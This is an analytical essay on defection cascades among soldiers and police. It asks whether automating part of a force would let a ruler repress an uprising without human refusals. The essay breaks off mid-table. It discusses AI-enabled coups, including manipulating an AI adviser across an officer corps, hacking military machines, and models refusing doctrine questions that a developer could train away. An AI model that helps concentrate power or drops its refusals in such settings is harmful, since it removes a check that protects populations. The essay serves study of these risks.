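# Defection cascades among soldiers and police when part of the force is automated

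## What a defection cascade is and why rulers fear one

A defection cascade is a chain of disobedience inside an army or police force. One unit refuses to act against the population, its refusal leads a second unit to refuse, the two together lead a third to refuse, and this may continue until the ruler has too few obedient units to stay in power. In *Apparent strength conceals instability in a model for the collapse of historical states* (2013), a mathematical model of rival factions within a state, defections form a cascade when they occur "as a direct result of other defections". If a hundred companies walk out on the same morning because nobody has paid them, the ruler is in just as much trouble, but this is not a cascade, because each company would have left without the others.

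Rulers are exposed to such chains because they cannot put down a crowd in person and need enforcers, meaning soldiers and police who will use force at home or threaten to. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that even a despot, such as a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome, might drive unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his palace soldiers "like men, by their opinion". Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* describes the modern form of the problem. A dictator needs the military to defeat mass movements, but the military can respond by staging a coup or by not fending off the uprising. Some dictators keep the army out of domestic repression. Milan Svolik wrote in The American Prospect (2012) that they may be knowingly accepting some danger from the masses in exchange for political control over their officers.

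Past cases give a rough measure of how much the army's choice matters to a ruler's survival. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, collected 40 "endgames" between 1946 and 2014. In each, a mostly peaceful movement demanded that a dictator go, the police failed to contain it, and the dictator turned to the army as the last line of defence. The army cracked down in 19 cases, withheld force or backed the opposition in 15, and staged a coup in 6. The ruler was gone within a year in 13 of the 15 cases where the army withheld force or backed the opposition, but still fell in 12 of the 19 where it cracked down.

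The gap between those two rates is real but smaller than one might expect. Part of it may reflect reverse causation, since armies have good reason to abandon a ruler who is about to fall anyway. The figures also record only what each army did as a whole, so they cannot show whether refusal spread from unit to unit or came down from the general staff.

### Refusal, desertion and changing sides

A unit is a group that obeys or disobeys together, such as a company, a regiment or a police squad. It defects when it refuses an order to use force, deserts or changes sides. A unit that refuses stays in the ranks but does not carry out the order, as when troops remain in their barracks. A unit that deserts leaves the force without joining the opposition. A unit that changes sides takes its weapons and training to the opposition.

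Scholars define "defection" differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, reserves the term for soldiers who leave the state's forces and openly rebel against them. Croissant and colleagues use it for a decision by the military as an institution, including coups but not individual desertions. A mutiny is a form of collective refusal in which soldiers stay in the force and confront their superiors with demands. A coup is a different kind of act because, as Dworschak points out, it takes far more coordination than defection, aims at the centre of power, and can happen without an uprising.

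The form of defection affects what the ruler loses. A company that refuses orders or deserts leaves the ruler with one fewer to send into the streets, though one that refuses may later return to duty. A company that changes sides may start shooting at the companies that stayed. The form a ruler should expect depends partly on whether the opponents are violent. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found in *Disaggregating Defection* that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, public criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching are more likely during violent campaigns. A cascade in front of an unarmed crowd will therefore probably consist of refusals, at least at first.

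### Granovetter's threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), set out the mathematics that much later work on cascades builds on. His main example was a riot. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before that person does. At that point, the perceived benefits of joining begin to outweigh the perceived costs. A few people, whom Granovetter called instigators, have a threshold of zero and will riot even if nobody else does. People who would never join have a threshold of 100%.

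Write F(x) for the share of people whose thresholds are x or less, and r(t) for the share who have joined by time t. In the next round, everyone whose threshold r(t) has reached will be taking part, so

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when a round adds nobody, which is to say where F(r) = r.

A graph gives the answer without algebra. The horizontal axis shows thresholds from 0 to 100%, and the height of a rising curve gives F(x). A 45-degree line from the bottom left corner marks the points where height equals horizontal distance. A vertical line from the present level of participation up to the curve gives participation in the next round. A horizontal line from there to the 45-degree line gives the starting position for the following round, and the two steps repeat. The path looks like a staircase that climbs as long as the curve lies above the 45-degree line and ends where they first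 meet. If the curve crosses the line there from above, the resting point is stable, as *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) also states, and participation drifts back to it after a small disturbance. At a crossing from below, a small push upwards makes participation climb to the next stable point.

In Granovetter's best-known example, a hundred people stand in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That activates the person with threshold 1, the two of them activate the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the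 riot ends with one participant.

The same calculation applies to an army. Suppose a ruler orders 100 companies to clear the capital, and their thresholds for refusing run from 0 to 99. One company refuses outright, so r is 1%. F(1%) is 2%, because two companies have thresholds of one or less, so the total rises to two in the next round. It keeps rising by one each round, and after a hundred rounds no company will fire. If the company with threshold 1 is replaced by a slightly more cautious one with threshold 2, F(1%) is only 1%. The curve touches the 45-degree line there, and the staircase ends. The other 99 companies carry out the order, and the ruler can arrest the one that refused.

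An observer would call the first army disloyal and the second loyal, although 99 of their 100 companies are the same. The second army is also much less safe than it looks, because the curve touches the line at 1% and then rises above it again. If any second company refused for a reason of its own, such as its captain having a brother in the crowd, the two companies with threshold 2 would follow and defection would spread through the whole army. This is why the spark matters, meaning the first defections, which are caused by something other than the defections of others. Instigators or accidents can cause them.

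The average threshold is a poor predictor of the outcome in this model. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around a mean of 25 in a group of 100. When the spread is narrow, only a handful of people end up rioting. As the spread widens, the final number rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, even though the average person is no more willing to riot than before. According to *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026), many low thresholds are not enough on their own, because thresholds must also be spread so that the chain can continue through every intermediate stage.

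Chance alone can leave a gap in the thresholds that stops a cascade. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, calculated the probability that a cascade with one instigator halts at any given size k. For this to happen, recruitment must continue unbroken up to k, and everyone who has not joined must have a threshold above k. The simplest case is a cascade that stops at the instigator. If the other 99 companies in an army of 100 draw their thresholds uniformly at random from 1 to 100, each has a 99% chance of needing more than one company to refuse before it does. The chance that all 99 do is 0.99^99, or about 37%. So in more than a third of such armies, no company would follow the first, and the soldiers' general mood would not distinguish these armies from the others.

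### How well the model fits soldiers

Granovetter built the model for choices whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make the same choice, and refusing an order to shoot looks like one of them.

One is the risk of punishment, which falls as more units refuse. Armies punish disobedience harshly, and a single company that refuses can expect the full penalty, but other troops have to be willing to make the arrests. Granovetter noted that a rioter's risk of arrest falls as the riot grows, and in the protest model of Leduc (2026), punishment no longer deters protesters once a protest passes a certain size, a "safety in numbers" effect. Both are about civilians, so applying them to soldiers is an inference, though a small one, because a ruler can use 99 companies to discipline one but cannot use 40 to discipline 60 with any confidence.

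Soldiers also defect because they don't want to fight on the losing side. Dworschak calls this bandwagoning, and reviews earlier work in which the risk of defection rises sharply once soldiers conclude that the government will fall. Each refusal gives the units still obeying more reason to believe it will.

Soldiers may refuse an order before they see anyone else refuse. In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, a game-theoretic study, repression becomes a coordination problem among the ruler's agents once dissent has grown strong enough. Agents who believe that others will ignore the order ignore it too, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to give it. This differs from Granovetter's account, where actors respond to what others have already done. It also helps explain why rulers fear cascades that have not started, since a rumour of disloyalty could have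 some of the same effect as a real refusal.

Other features of an army fit Granovetter's models badly. He thought the models had the most promise in situations with "few institutionalized precedents and little preexisting structure", and an army has a great deal of both. *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (Albrecht and Ohl, 2016) argues that accounts of military behaviour in uprisings often go wrong by ignoring hierarchy, since generals and privates face different constraints. A general can bring a whole division with him when he defects. In Yemen in 2011, by the Belfer Center's account, General Ali Mohsen joined the resistance and members of his division followed him. A count of defecting units would show a sudden jump, but the cause would be one man's decision and his subordinates' obedience.

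Army units that stay loyal can open fire on a unit that refuses orders, whereas people who stay out of a riot are mostly bystanders. Rulers sometimes arrange for this in advance. Dworschak describes counterbalancing, the practice of keeping several armed forces under separate commands so that loyal ones can act against a rogue one. The danger of refusing then depends on which units remain loyal, where they are and how well armed they are, which a simple count doesn't capture.

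Soldiers may also not know how many others have defected. Granovetter allowed for people who misjudge how many others have acted, or who cannot tell because those others keep quiet. He also said his model would be of little interest if nearly all thresholds were 0% or 100%, because hardly anyone's behaviour would then depend on anyone else's. He borrowed an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. Some armies may likewise collapse because their units respond to the same event. When the ruler has already fled the country, every unit has the same reason to stop fighting, so a rapid collapse does not prove that any unit copied its neighbours.

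### Partial automation

A force is partly automated when machines have replaced some of its units. Equipment that human soldiers carry or drive does not count, because those soldiers can still refuse. The machines range from remotely operated vehicles and drones, with a person controlling every shot, to autonomous systems that select and engage targets without one. The automated share is the percentage of units that machines have replaced, regardless of firepower. If 10 of a force's 100 units are machines, the share is 10%.

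In Granovetter's terms, a machine unit that always obeys has a threshold of 100%. This simplification suits some machines better than others. A remotely operated vehicle has an operator who can refuse to use it, so refusal is still possible, but it depends on fewer people, who are away from the scene. Even an autonomous system needs people to arm it, repair it and give it orders. No ruler has yet faced a mass uprising with a largely automated force, so every claim about what such a force would do is an inference from models or from the conduct of human troops.

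On one view, automating a small share of the force would be enough to save a ruler, because a few units that never defect could stop the cascade early or crush the first company to refuse. On another, the remaining humans would still decide the outcome, since a ruler who has replaced a tenth of the army depends on the other nine tenths almost as much as before. Others doubt that the growing number of refusals decides such crises at all, and think the outcome depends on the few commanders whose orders the rest of the force follows.

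## The case that a small automated share would be enough

Most people who hold something like this view began with a larger claim, that machines could free a ruler from needing human enforcers at all. The claim about a small share comes from asking how much of the force a ruler would have to automate. If a cascade depends on a handful of early refusals, or on soldiers' belief that the ruler will lose power, then replacing 5 or 10 units in 100 might achieve most of what replacing all of them would.

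### Ruling without having to satisfy the enforcers

The political scientist Heather Roff set out the larger claim in a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. The debate over autonomous weapons dealt mostly with war, but Roff asked what an authoritarian government might do with them at home. She started from the work of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which leaders survive by satisfying a "winning coalition" of supporters they cannot do without. Soldiers and police are expensive supporters because they want pay and status, and a ruler has to worry about what they will do if they don't get enough of either. Roff argued that a ruler would not have to satisfy autonomous weapons in this way.

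In Roff's account, the ruler can also turn the weapons on the rest of the coalition. If the weapons were linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity, they could frighten supporters whose loyalty the ruler used to buy. Even a partly automated force could do this, because machines do not have to outnumber the remaining humans to intimidate them.

Roff considered two objections. The first is that a ruler needs institutions, and the people in them expect something in return for their support. She agreed that this had been true of every regime so far, but replied that none of them had been able to do without "fickle humans" in its system of violence. The second is that people eventually rise up against constant terror. Roff thought this would depend on the regime's type, resources, foreign aid and technology, and that even a few successes would attract imitators.

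There is no precedent, so both possibilities remain open and her answer to the first objection is weak. Her argument also concerns a ruler who no longer needs a large human force, rather than one who has replaced only a tenth of it.

### A few operators under guard

A reader's comment under Roff's post comes closer to the small-share claim, and it does not require autonomous weapons. The commenter argued that even riot-control robots that need heavy remote human supervision would reduce the number of loyalists a regime needs to survive. The operators could be fewer than the police they replaced, and superiors could use digital records to check what each operator did. The operators would also be less willing to sacrifice themselves in combat, and they would work unarmed at a small number of sites, where a few armed loyalists could control many of them.

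In Granovetter's terms, the guards raise the operators' thresholds for refusing without improving the operators' opinion of the ruler. Refusing becomes safer for a company in the street as others join in, but an operator with an armed guard at the door stays in danger as long as that guard is loyal, whatever is happening across the city. The ruler depends heavily on the guards, but can choose and reward a few dozen guards much more carefully than an army. However, if the guards at one site change sides, the ruler may lose every machine controlled from there.

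Very few operators may eventually be needed. In January 2026 the Chinese army demonstrated one operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones, according to DroneXL (2026). At that ratio, 50 people could direct 10,000 drones. But moving a crowd out of a square without killing anyone is much harder than flying in a military display, and robots doing that might need far more attention from operators.

The commenter also thought that robots could make a spark less likely. Human police sometimes use force to protect themselves, and robots would have less need to. They could rely more on nonlethal weapons and give protesters fewer powerful symbols. Fewer deaths would presumably give the human units less reason to refuse.

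### Why a fraction of the army can be enough for a coup

The most explicit statement that automating part of a force might be enough concerns coups. It appears in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They describe human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as "a crucial check on power", which advanced AI could remove by letting leaders replace people with systems loyal to one person.

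They do not expect such loyalty by default, since there would be pressure for military AI to follow the law, but they think a head of state might overcome that pressure, especially in a crisis. In one of their scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers as tensions with a rival rise. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear priority between the two, so they carry out some illegal orders.

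Forethought argues that automating even part of the military could be dangerous, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. It cites even smaller examples from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon and 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The rest of an army may stay out because it fears bloodshed, because it believes the coup is popular, or because nobody understands what is happening until it is over. In Gabon, however, French troops intervened and restored the president within days.

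These numbers do not apply to uprisings, because coup plotters want the rest of the army to do nothing, while a ruler facing a mass uprising usually needs it to act. Few of the rulers in Croissant and colleagues' cases survived for long once the army would not act. The example of ten soldiers in Ghana therefore does not show how many machines would be needed to clear several hundred thousand people from a capital.

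The comparison with a coup is closer if the machines can handle the crowd on their own. The ruler then needs the human units only to stay neutral, as coup plotters do. The number of machines required depends on the size of the uprising and could be a small share of a large army. But if protests lasted for weeks in twenty cities, the ruler would need many more machines than coup plotters would.

The role of expectations does carry over. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating an impression of inevitable success. It suggests that someone with superior hacking abilities could break into military communications to create that impression, or make an AI adviser used across the officer corps recommend the coup to everyone at once. A ruler, who would already control most of the communication channels, could use similar methods to persuade wavering units that all the others were holding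 firm.

Forethought also assumes far more advanced technology than a small fleet of police robots. Its argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and cyber offence, and Forethought worries most about fully autonomous systems deployed widely across a military. The "fraction" is the part of those forces that a plotter would have to control.

### Two checks that automation weakens

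*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process, in which AI takes over human roles in the economy, culture and the state without anybody necessarily seizing power. It argues that a security force made up of people ties a government to human values in two ways. The government cannot antagonise the force too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population its members come from, because the force could overthrow the government or let others do so. Members of the force can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation.

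They think automation weakens both checks. They add that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put real pressure on institutions. Human soldiers might then never receive the order that would have divided them.

Automation would probably weaken the two checks, refusal and neutrality, at different rates. Each human unit that a ruler replaces leaves one fewer that can refuse orders. But the remaining units can still let the government fall by staying neutral, until the machines can hold off an uprising without them. Kulveit and colleagues write about AI that could "massively automate the security apparatus", so their argument does not depend on how much automation that takes. The small-share view holds only if a small automated share can hold off an uprising alone, or if a few machines can keep the human units obedient.

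### Statements of the view in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. His main fear about fully autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Business Today (2026) reported in March that he had contrasted human soldiers, who can refuse unlawful commands, with an army of 10 million autonomous drones that a single leader could in theory control.

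Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, similarly says that people trying to seize or entrench power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that advanced AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, raises the possibility that robot soldiers will follow orders human soldiers would balk at, and that mass protests will become relatively easy to ignore.

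These statements are about replacing human cooperation on a large scale, so they offer little help in deciding whether automating a tenth of a force would be enough. The tools to model this have existed since Granovetter's paper, but no published study seems to have used them to work out how a small number of machine units would affect a cascade of refusals among soldiers.

### The argument in four premises

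With the threshold model added, these arguments can support a stronger case than any of their proponents has made:

1. A defection cascade needs early movers, meaning units that refuse when few or no others have.
2. A ruler can replace those units with machines.
3. The machines never refuse.
4. If part of the force is certain to stay loyal, the other units will expect the ruler to survive and will be slower to defect.

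A ruler might prevent a cascade from starting by using machines to replace the soldiers and police who would defect first. If one started anyway, the part of the force that stayed loyal might keep it small. Both effects depend on the machines' obedience, so the third premise matters most.

The first premise follows from Granovetter's model. In the army whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, if the ruler automates the one company with threshold zero, nobody refuses. Whether real armies work like this depends on how much soldiers respond to one another. The evidence comes from studies of whether desertion spreads, and from garrisons that changed sides within days, as Petrograd's did in 1917. But if a garrison's units all turned because of the same news or a general's order, there were no early movers whose replacement would have saved the ruler.

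To apply the second premise directly, a ruler must know which units would refuse first. Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to "detect pockets of disloyalty forming" in a population, and a ruler could try the same methods on soldiers. Armies' past record of spotting disloyalty is therefore relevant, as are calculations that compare replacing likely refusers with replacing people at random.

A ruler without that knowledge could still send machines to the first confrontation. No human unit would then be ordered to fire, so even a company with threshold zero would have no order to refuse. But the human units would hear what the machines had done, and might refuse the next order because of it.

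The third premise is not true of every AI system. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested language models on military doctrine and measured how often they declined to answer questions about conduct the doctrine allows. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never declined, while DeepSeek R1 did so in nine categories of doctrine. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused some questions about weapons control status, apparently because terms such as "engage" set off their safety filters. These are older models answering test questions, and a developer could probably train such refusals away.

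Some refusals are deliberate. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Companies can also refuse to supply a government. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had rejected contract language from the US Defense Department because it did too little to prevent Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons. The department's spokesman said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement.

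A determined ruler could look for another supplier or use simpler software. According to Forethought, designers build today's military AI systems only to follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping their use legal. For remotely operated machines, the third premise is therefore about the operators, and evidence on whether distance makes people more willing to use force is relevant.

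Machines could also stop obeying because someone else had taken control of them. The World Economic Forum's *What Star Wars can teach us about the loyalty of robots* (2016) asked whether someone could reprogram or hack a military machine into defecting. Forethought warns that many autonomous systems might share the same vulnerabilities, which would let an attacker disable or seize a large number at once. Unlike units in a cascade, the machines would not be responding to one another. The ruler could lose the whole automated share in a few minutes while every human unit was still obeying.

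Forethought also tentatively proposes a rule against autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave only the human army to deal with a domestic insurrection. If a government kept to that rule, refusal by human soldiers would matter as much as it does now.

If a spark occurs despite the machines, the argument depends on the fourth premise. A machine unit guarding the palace gives soldiers less reason to join the defectors, because it makes the ruler's fall less certain. If the unit can also arrest or fire on the first company that refuses, it adds to the risk of refusing when that risk is already highest. But this works only if soldiers take the machines into account, and a captain who looks to what other captains have done may ignore how many machines are still obeying.

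The closest historical evidence comes from human loyalist units, including those that rulers filled with members of their own ethnic group. The comparison is imperfect because other soldiers could always wonder whether a palace guard would change sides too. Soldiers who were sure that the machines would not change sides might be more reluctant to defect than soldiers facing a human guard, but only if they also believed that the machines could win.

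## The case that the remaining humans would still decide

Soldiers have reason to fear loyal machines only while people keep those machines running. When a ruler replaces a company of soldiers with robots, the power to refuse orders passes from those soldiers to the people who steer, repair, supply and connect the robots. The companies that are still human keep all the power they had, and the ruler now needs these specialists too.

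### Why automation needs organisation

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, gave a general reason for this dependence in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Texas National Security Review, 2023). He argued that AI does well in business because companies and markets have already created orderly conditions, with plentiful data and clear goals. War is much less orderly because an enemy is trying to disrupt those conditions. An army that wants to automate has to create the order itself, which takes people to prepare the data, set the system's goals and step in when conditions change.

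Lindsay was writing about war, but a ruler at home starts with more information than a general abroad, because the state already has street maps, population registers and cameras. Routine policing may be closer to the business settings Lindsay describes than to a battlefield. Much of that advantage could disappear during a mass uprising, as crowds change their tactics and officials stop coming to work. But AI that handles disorder better would need less human support than Lindsay expected in 2023.

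### The people behind the machines

The war in Ukraine gives the best current evidence of how many people military robots need. RAND's April 2026 commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* noted that people still operate most ground robots remotely, so the robots do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs. When a reporter for Washington Monthly (2026) visited NC13, a Ukrainian unit that attacks with ground robots, the unit was sending three explosive robots towards a Russian bunker. The mission took a commander, a navigator and three operators more than five hours. Any one of the operators could have stopped a robot by putting down the controls, and the commander could have stopped all three by calling off the mission.

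Some of this dependence is a matter of policy, which a ruler could change. Ukraine wants a human operator always to make the final decision to move, fire or detonate, according to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series*. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that by September 2025, Ukrainian forces had flown over a hundred missions with software that lets a group of drones select which of them strikes first.

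Maintainers also have power over an automated force, but their refusal to work would take longer to have an effect. In 2025 a single Ukrainian robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, with no soldier beside it. Its unit reloaded and serviced it every 48 hours, according to razomua.media's *A robot doesn't bleed*. If the technicians had walked out, the robot would probably have been useless within days. An interviewee told vctr.media that every combat unit needs a workshop staffed by network engineers, radio technicians, mechanics and welders. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) had already found that unmanned systems required many more repair technicians than crewed ones.

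Suppliers matter most when machines wear out quickly. Mukhina's *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (2026) reports a unit commander's statement in August 2026 that robots near the Ukrainian city of Kupiansk, which once lasted 12 to 15 missions, now last three or four. Thirty missions would therefore use up eight to ten robots instead of two or three. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute, cites a 2024 estimate that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to stay effective. But protesters rarely have anything like the Russian army's drones and jammers, so a police robot should last longer. An uprising might also be over before a supplier's refusal had much effect. A supplier has more influence in the years before an uprising, while the ruler is still building the force.

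The people who run communications can act much faster. The NC13 robots had satellite links through Starlink, and a technician told Washington Monthly that an operator could control one "from New York". Such a link lets a ruler keep operators far from any crowd, but whoever runs the network could cut off every machine at once. A ruler who shuts down mobile networks to stop protesters organising also needs engineers to keep a separate channel open for the robots.

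Robots are least able to replace the people who hold ground and make arrests. A Ukrainian instructor quoted in eNCA's *'People, not robots'* (2026) said in August that a unit holds territory only when people are standing there. The robot that held out for 45 days is a partial counterexample, but it held out by threatening to shoot anyone who came near. In the summer of 2025, NC13 used aerial drones and ground robots to make a group of Russian soldiers surrender, but a Ukrainian soldier still approached once the prisoners were lying on the ground.

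A ruler facing an unarmed crowd usually wants to disperse it without a massacre and imprison the organisers. Somebody has to search and handcuff them, drive them to the cells and guard them. If the human police refused, armed robots could still threaten or kill people, but the ruler would have lost most of the milder options. Heavy killing could also give other human units a reason to refuse.

### When one refusal stops ten machines

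Automation can make each remaining person more important. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 police officers and replaces 500 of them with 500 machines, each able to do one officer's work. One operator runs ten machines, so the ruler needs 50 operators. The ruler loses 0.1% of the force when an officer refuses and 1% when an operator does. Stopping half the force used to take 500 refusals, but now the 50 operators can do it by refusing.

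If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the average loss from this half of the force is the same size, at 25 officers before automation and 25 machines after it. But the loss varies more after automation, which raises both the chance that nobody refuses and the chance of a serious loss. Among 500 officers, somebody is practically certain to refuse, but the chance that 50 or more do so is far below one in ten thousand. Among 50 operators, there is an 8% chance that nobody refuses (0.95^50) and a 10% chance that at least five do, which would idle 50 or more machines.

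Because refusals in a cascade trigger further refusals, one crew can decide whether the whole army refuses. In the earlier army of 100 companies with thresholds from 0 to 99, suppose the ruler replaces the ten companies with thresholds 10 to 19 with machines, all controlled by a single crew. The companies with thresholds 0 to 9 refuse one after another, for a total of ten refusals. If the crew's threshold is ten or less, it has stopped all ten machine companies by this point. If the other companies count this as ten more refusals, the total reaches 20, the company with threshold 20 refuses, and the chain runs through the rest of the army, leaving the ruler with no companies. If the crew's threshold is 11 or more, the chain stops at ten refusals and the ruler keeps 90 companies.

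The result depends on how soldiers count refusals. If they see only one more crew refusing, the total rises to 11, the company with a threshold of 20 does not join, and the ruler keeps 80 human companies but loses the machines. The ruler could divide the machines among ten crews so that no single crew could stop them all, but that would take more operators and lose part of the benefit of automation.

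### How quickly the need for people is shrinking

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Most were simple supply runs. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the leading users of ground robots, about 95% of robot tasks were logistics or evacuation and only 2% were combat (Bidochko, September 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*).

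Robots are also taking on more combat, though they still do little of it. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), NC13's commander says the unit sends two explosive robots to destroy a dugout where it would otherwise need up to eight people. The unit had carried out more than 60 assault and special operations in nine months. Using robots kept soldiers out of danger, but the army can't necessarily do without those soldiers, because the robots still needed crews and technicians. In November, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots to attack Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

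Losing robots can also force an army to use people again. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses made Russia return to using troops and armour for supply runs. Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukraine's own General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022, so the scale of the effect is uncertain.

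The number of machines per operator is rising faster in the air than on the ground. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) describes a Ukrainian group in which one pilot handles up to five bomber drones, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up its strike. DevDroid's ground robots could drive themselves only across short stretches without a signal before an operator took over again. An officer in the same report warned that automating drone launches from ground robots increases the number of people needed.

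Ukrainians working on ground robots expect much more. According to the Lowy Institute, Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, argued that units actively using them could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. In August, some brigades were testing a robot whose onboard AI controlled its heavy machine gun, its manufacturer said in eNCA's *Military shake-up poses little threat to Ukraine's drone revolution* (2026). In September, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told Livingstone that he wanted humanoid-like robots at the front within six months and an assault without infantry within a year (*Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*, 2026). The front-line work in his promotional video was still too complicated for Ukraine's robots at the time.

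In some ways, a capital city would be easier for robots than the battlefield in Ukraine, because its streets are paved and have no mines, and the ruler controls the networks. Moving robots around a city may therefore take fewer people than it does in Ukraine. The war is a much weaker guide to how many people a ruler would need to disperse a crowd and make arrests.

### Whether a ruler could trust autonomous machines

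The argument about human dependence would lose much of its force if the number of operators fell to almost zero. But the legal theorist Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. These states control people by threatening punishment and encouraging loyalty to the nation or the party. An AI agent cannot be frightened by prison and could only simulate loyalty. It might also copy itself or move beyond the state's borders, and outsiders could hack or misuse it. Veitch adds that automation would create more redundant and disaffected citizens, which would presumably mean larger crowds for the ruler to face.

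The point about loyalty is weaker than it looks, because a rifle has no loyalty and nobody can punish it, yet rulers do not find rifles unreliable for that reason. A machine's effect on a cascade depends on whether it carries out the order. A machine without human motives is also immune to much of what makes soldiers defect, such as unpaid wages or a brother in the crowd. If it misbehaves, the ruler can try to switch it off or retrain it.

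Veitch's argument therefore also depends on the claim that autonomous systems will develop in ways their owners cannot predict or correct. He asserts this with little evidence. If he is right, the machines might disobey, contrary to the small-share argument's premise that they never refuse. His argument does not apply to the remotely operated vehicles that did most of the robot work in Ukraine in 2026. A ruler who took his warning seriously would also want trusted people to watch the autonomous machines and be able to stop them, and those people could refuse orders too.

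### Few operators, under guard

The usual reply is that a ruler can control a few operators much more easily than an army. The commenter under Roff's post imagined the operators working unarmed at a handful of guarded sites. Militaries are already moving in this direction, since according to RUSI's commentary, small teams can work from protected positions when one person can supervise many drones. In the invented example, the ruler would have to watch 50 operators instead of 500 officers, or at least 150 if their posts were staffed around the clock in eight-hour shifts.

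Operators may also be easy to replace. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes a 54-year-old Ukrainian soldier who learned to drive a supply robot in several days. If a loyal soldier can take over that quickly, an operator's refusal delays the ruler by days at most, and by only minutes if a trained substitute is already in the room. But driving supplies down a road is much simpler than controlling a crowd, and training on traditional remotely piloted weapons takes three to four weeks, according to RUSI's commentary.

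The reply works less well for technicians. An armed guard can see whether an operator is driving a robot towards the crowd, but may not know whether an engineer is repairing a radio or secretly making it worse. Replacing a network engineer also probably takes longer than replacing a driver. In August 2026 the commander of a Ukrainian robot unit told the news agency AFP, in a report that eNCA republished, that his biggest challenge was a shortage of trained people. Technicians can also work slowly without openly refusing, and Dahl and colleagues found that nonviolent campaigns make such shirking more likely.

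Today's machines need many people, as the human-dependence view holds, but this makes a ruler vulnerable only if those people are willing to refuse and hard to replace. Automation changes who they are, how many there are and how closely the ruler can watch them.

Measured ratios of humans to machines in internal-security work would do much to settle the question. The human count should include operators, technicians, network staff, relief shifts and the officers who make arrests. If ten police robots need 15 people, the ruler has mostly replaced one group of enforcers with another, but if they need only two, the ruler could realistically guard those two.

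One documented case of operators refusing to use machines against a crowd could show how long the machines stood idle, who took over the controls, and whether other crews or the human units in the street joined the refusal. The ratios cannot show any of this, although a single case would not show how often operators refuse.

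## The case that commanders decide, not a spreading count of refusals

Putting guards over operators makes sense if a ruler's survival depends on the people who carry out orders. But many scholars of military politics think an army's response to an uprising depends on what its senior officers expect to happen. In their view, soldiers who refuse are mostly following their commanders' decision or guessing what it will be. If these scholars are right, a ruler could replace most of the army's companies with machines and still fall because a few generals kept the machines in their depots.

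### Two commanders who watch each other

Suppose two generals each command half of an army, and the ruler orders both to clear the capital. Each can pass the order on or hold the troops back. If both pass it on, the crackdown succeeds and the ruler survives. If both hold back, the ruler falls and the generals keep their posts under the next government. If only one passes it on, the army splits, and each general risks prison or a fight with the other's troops. In this invented example, the first number for each outcome is its value to General A, and the second is its value to General B.

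| | B passes the order on | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
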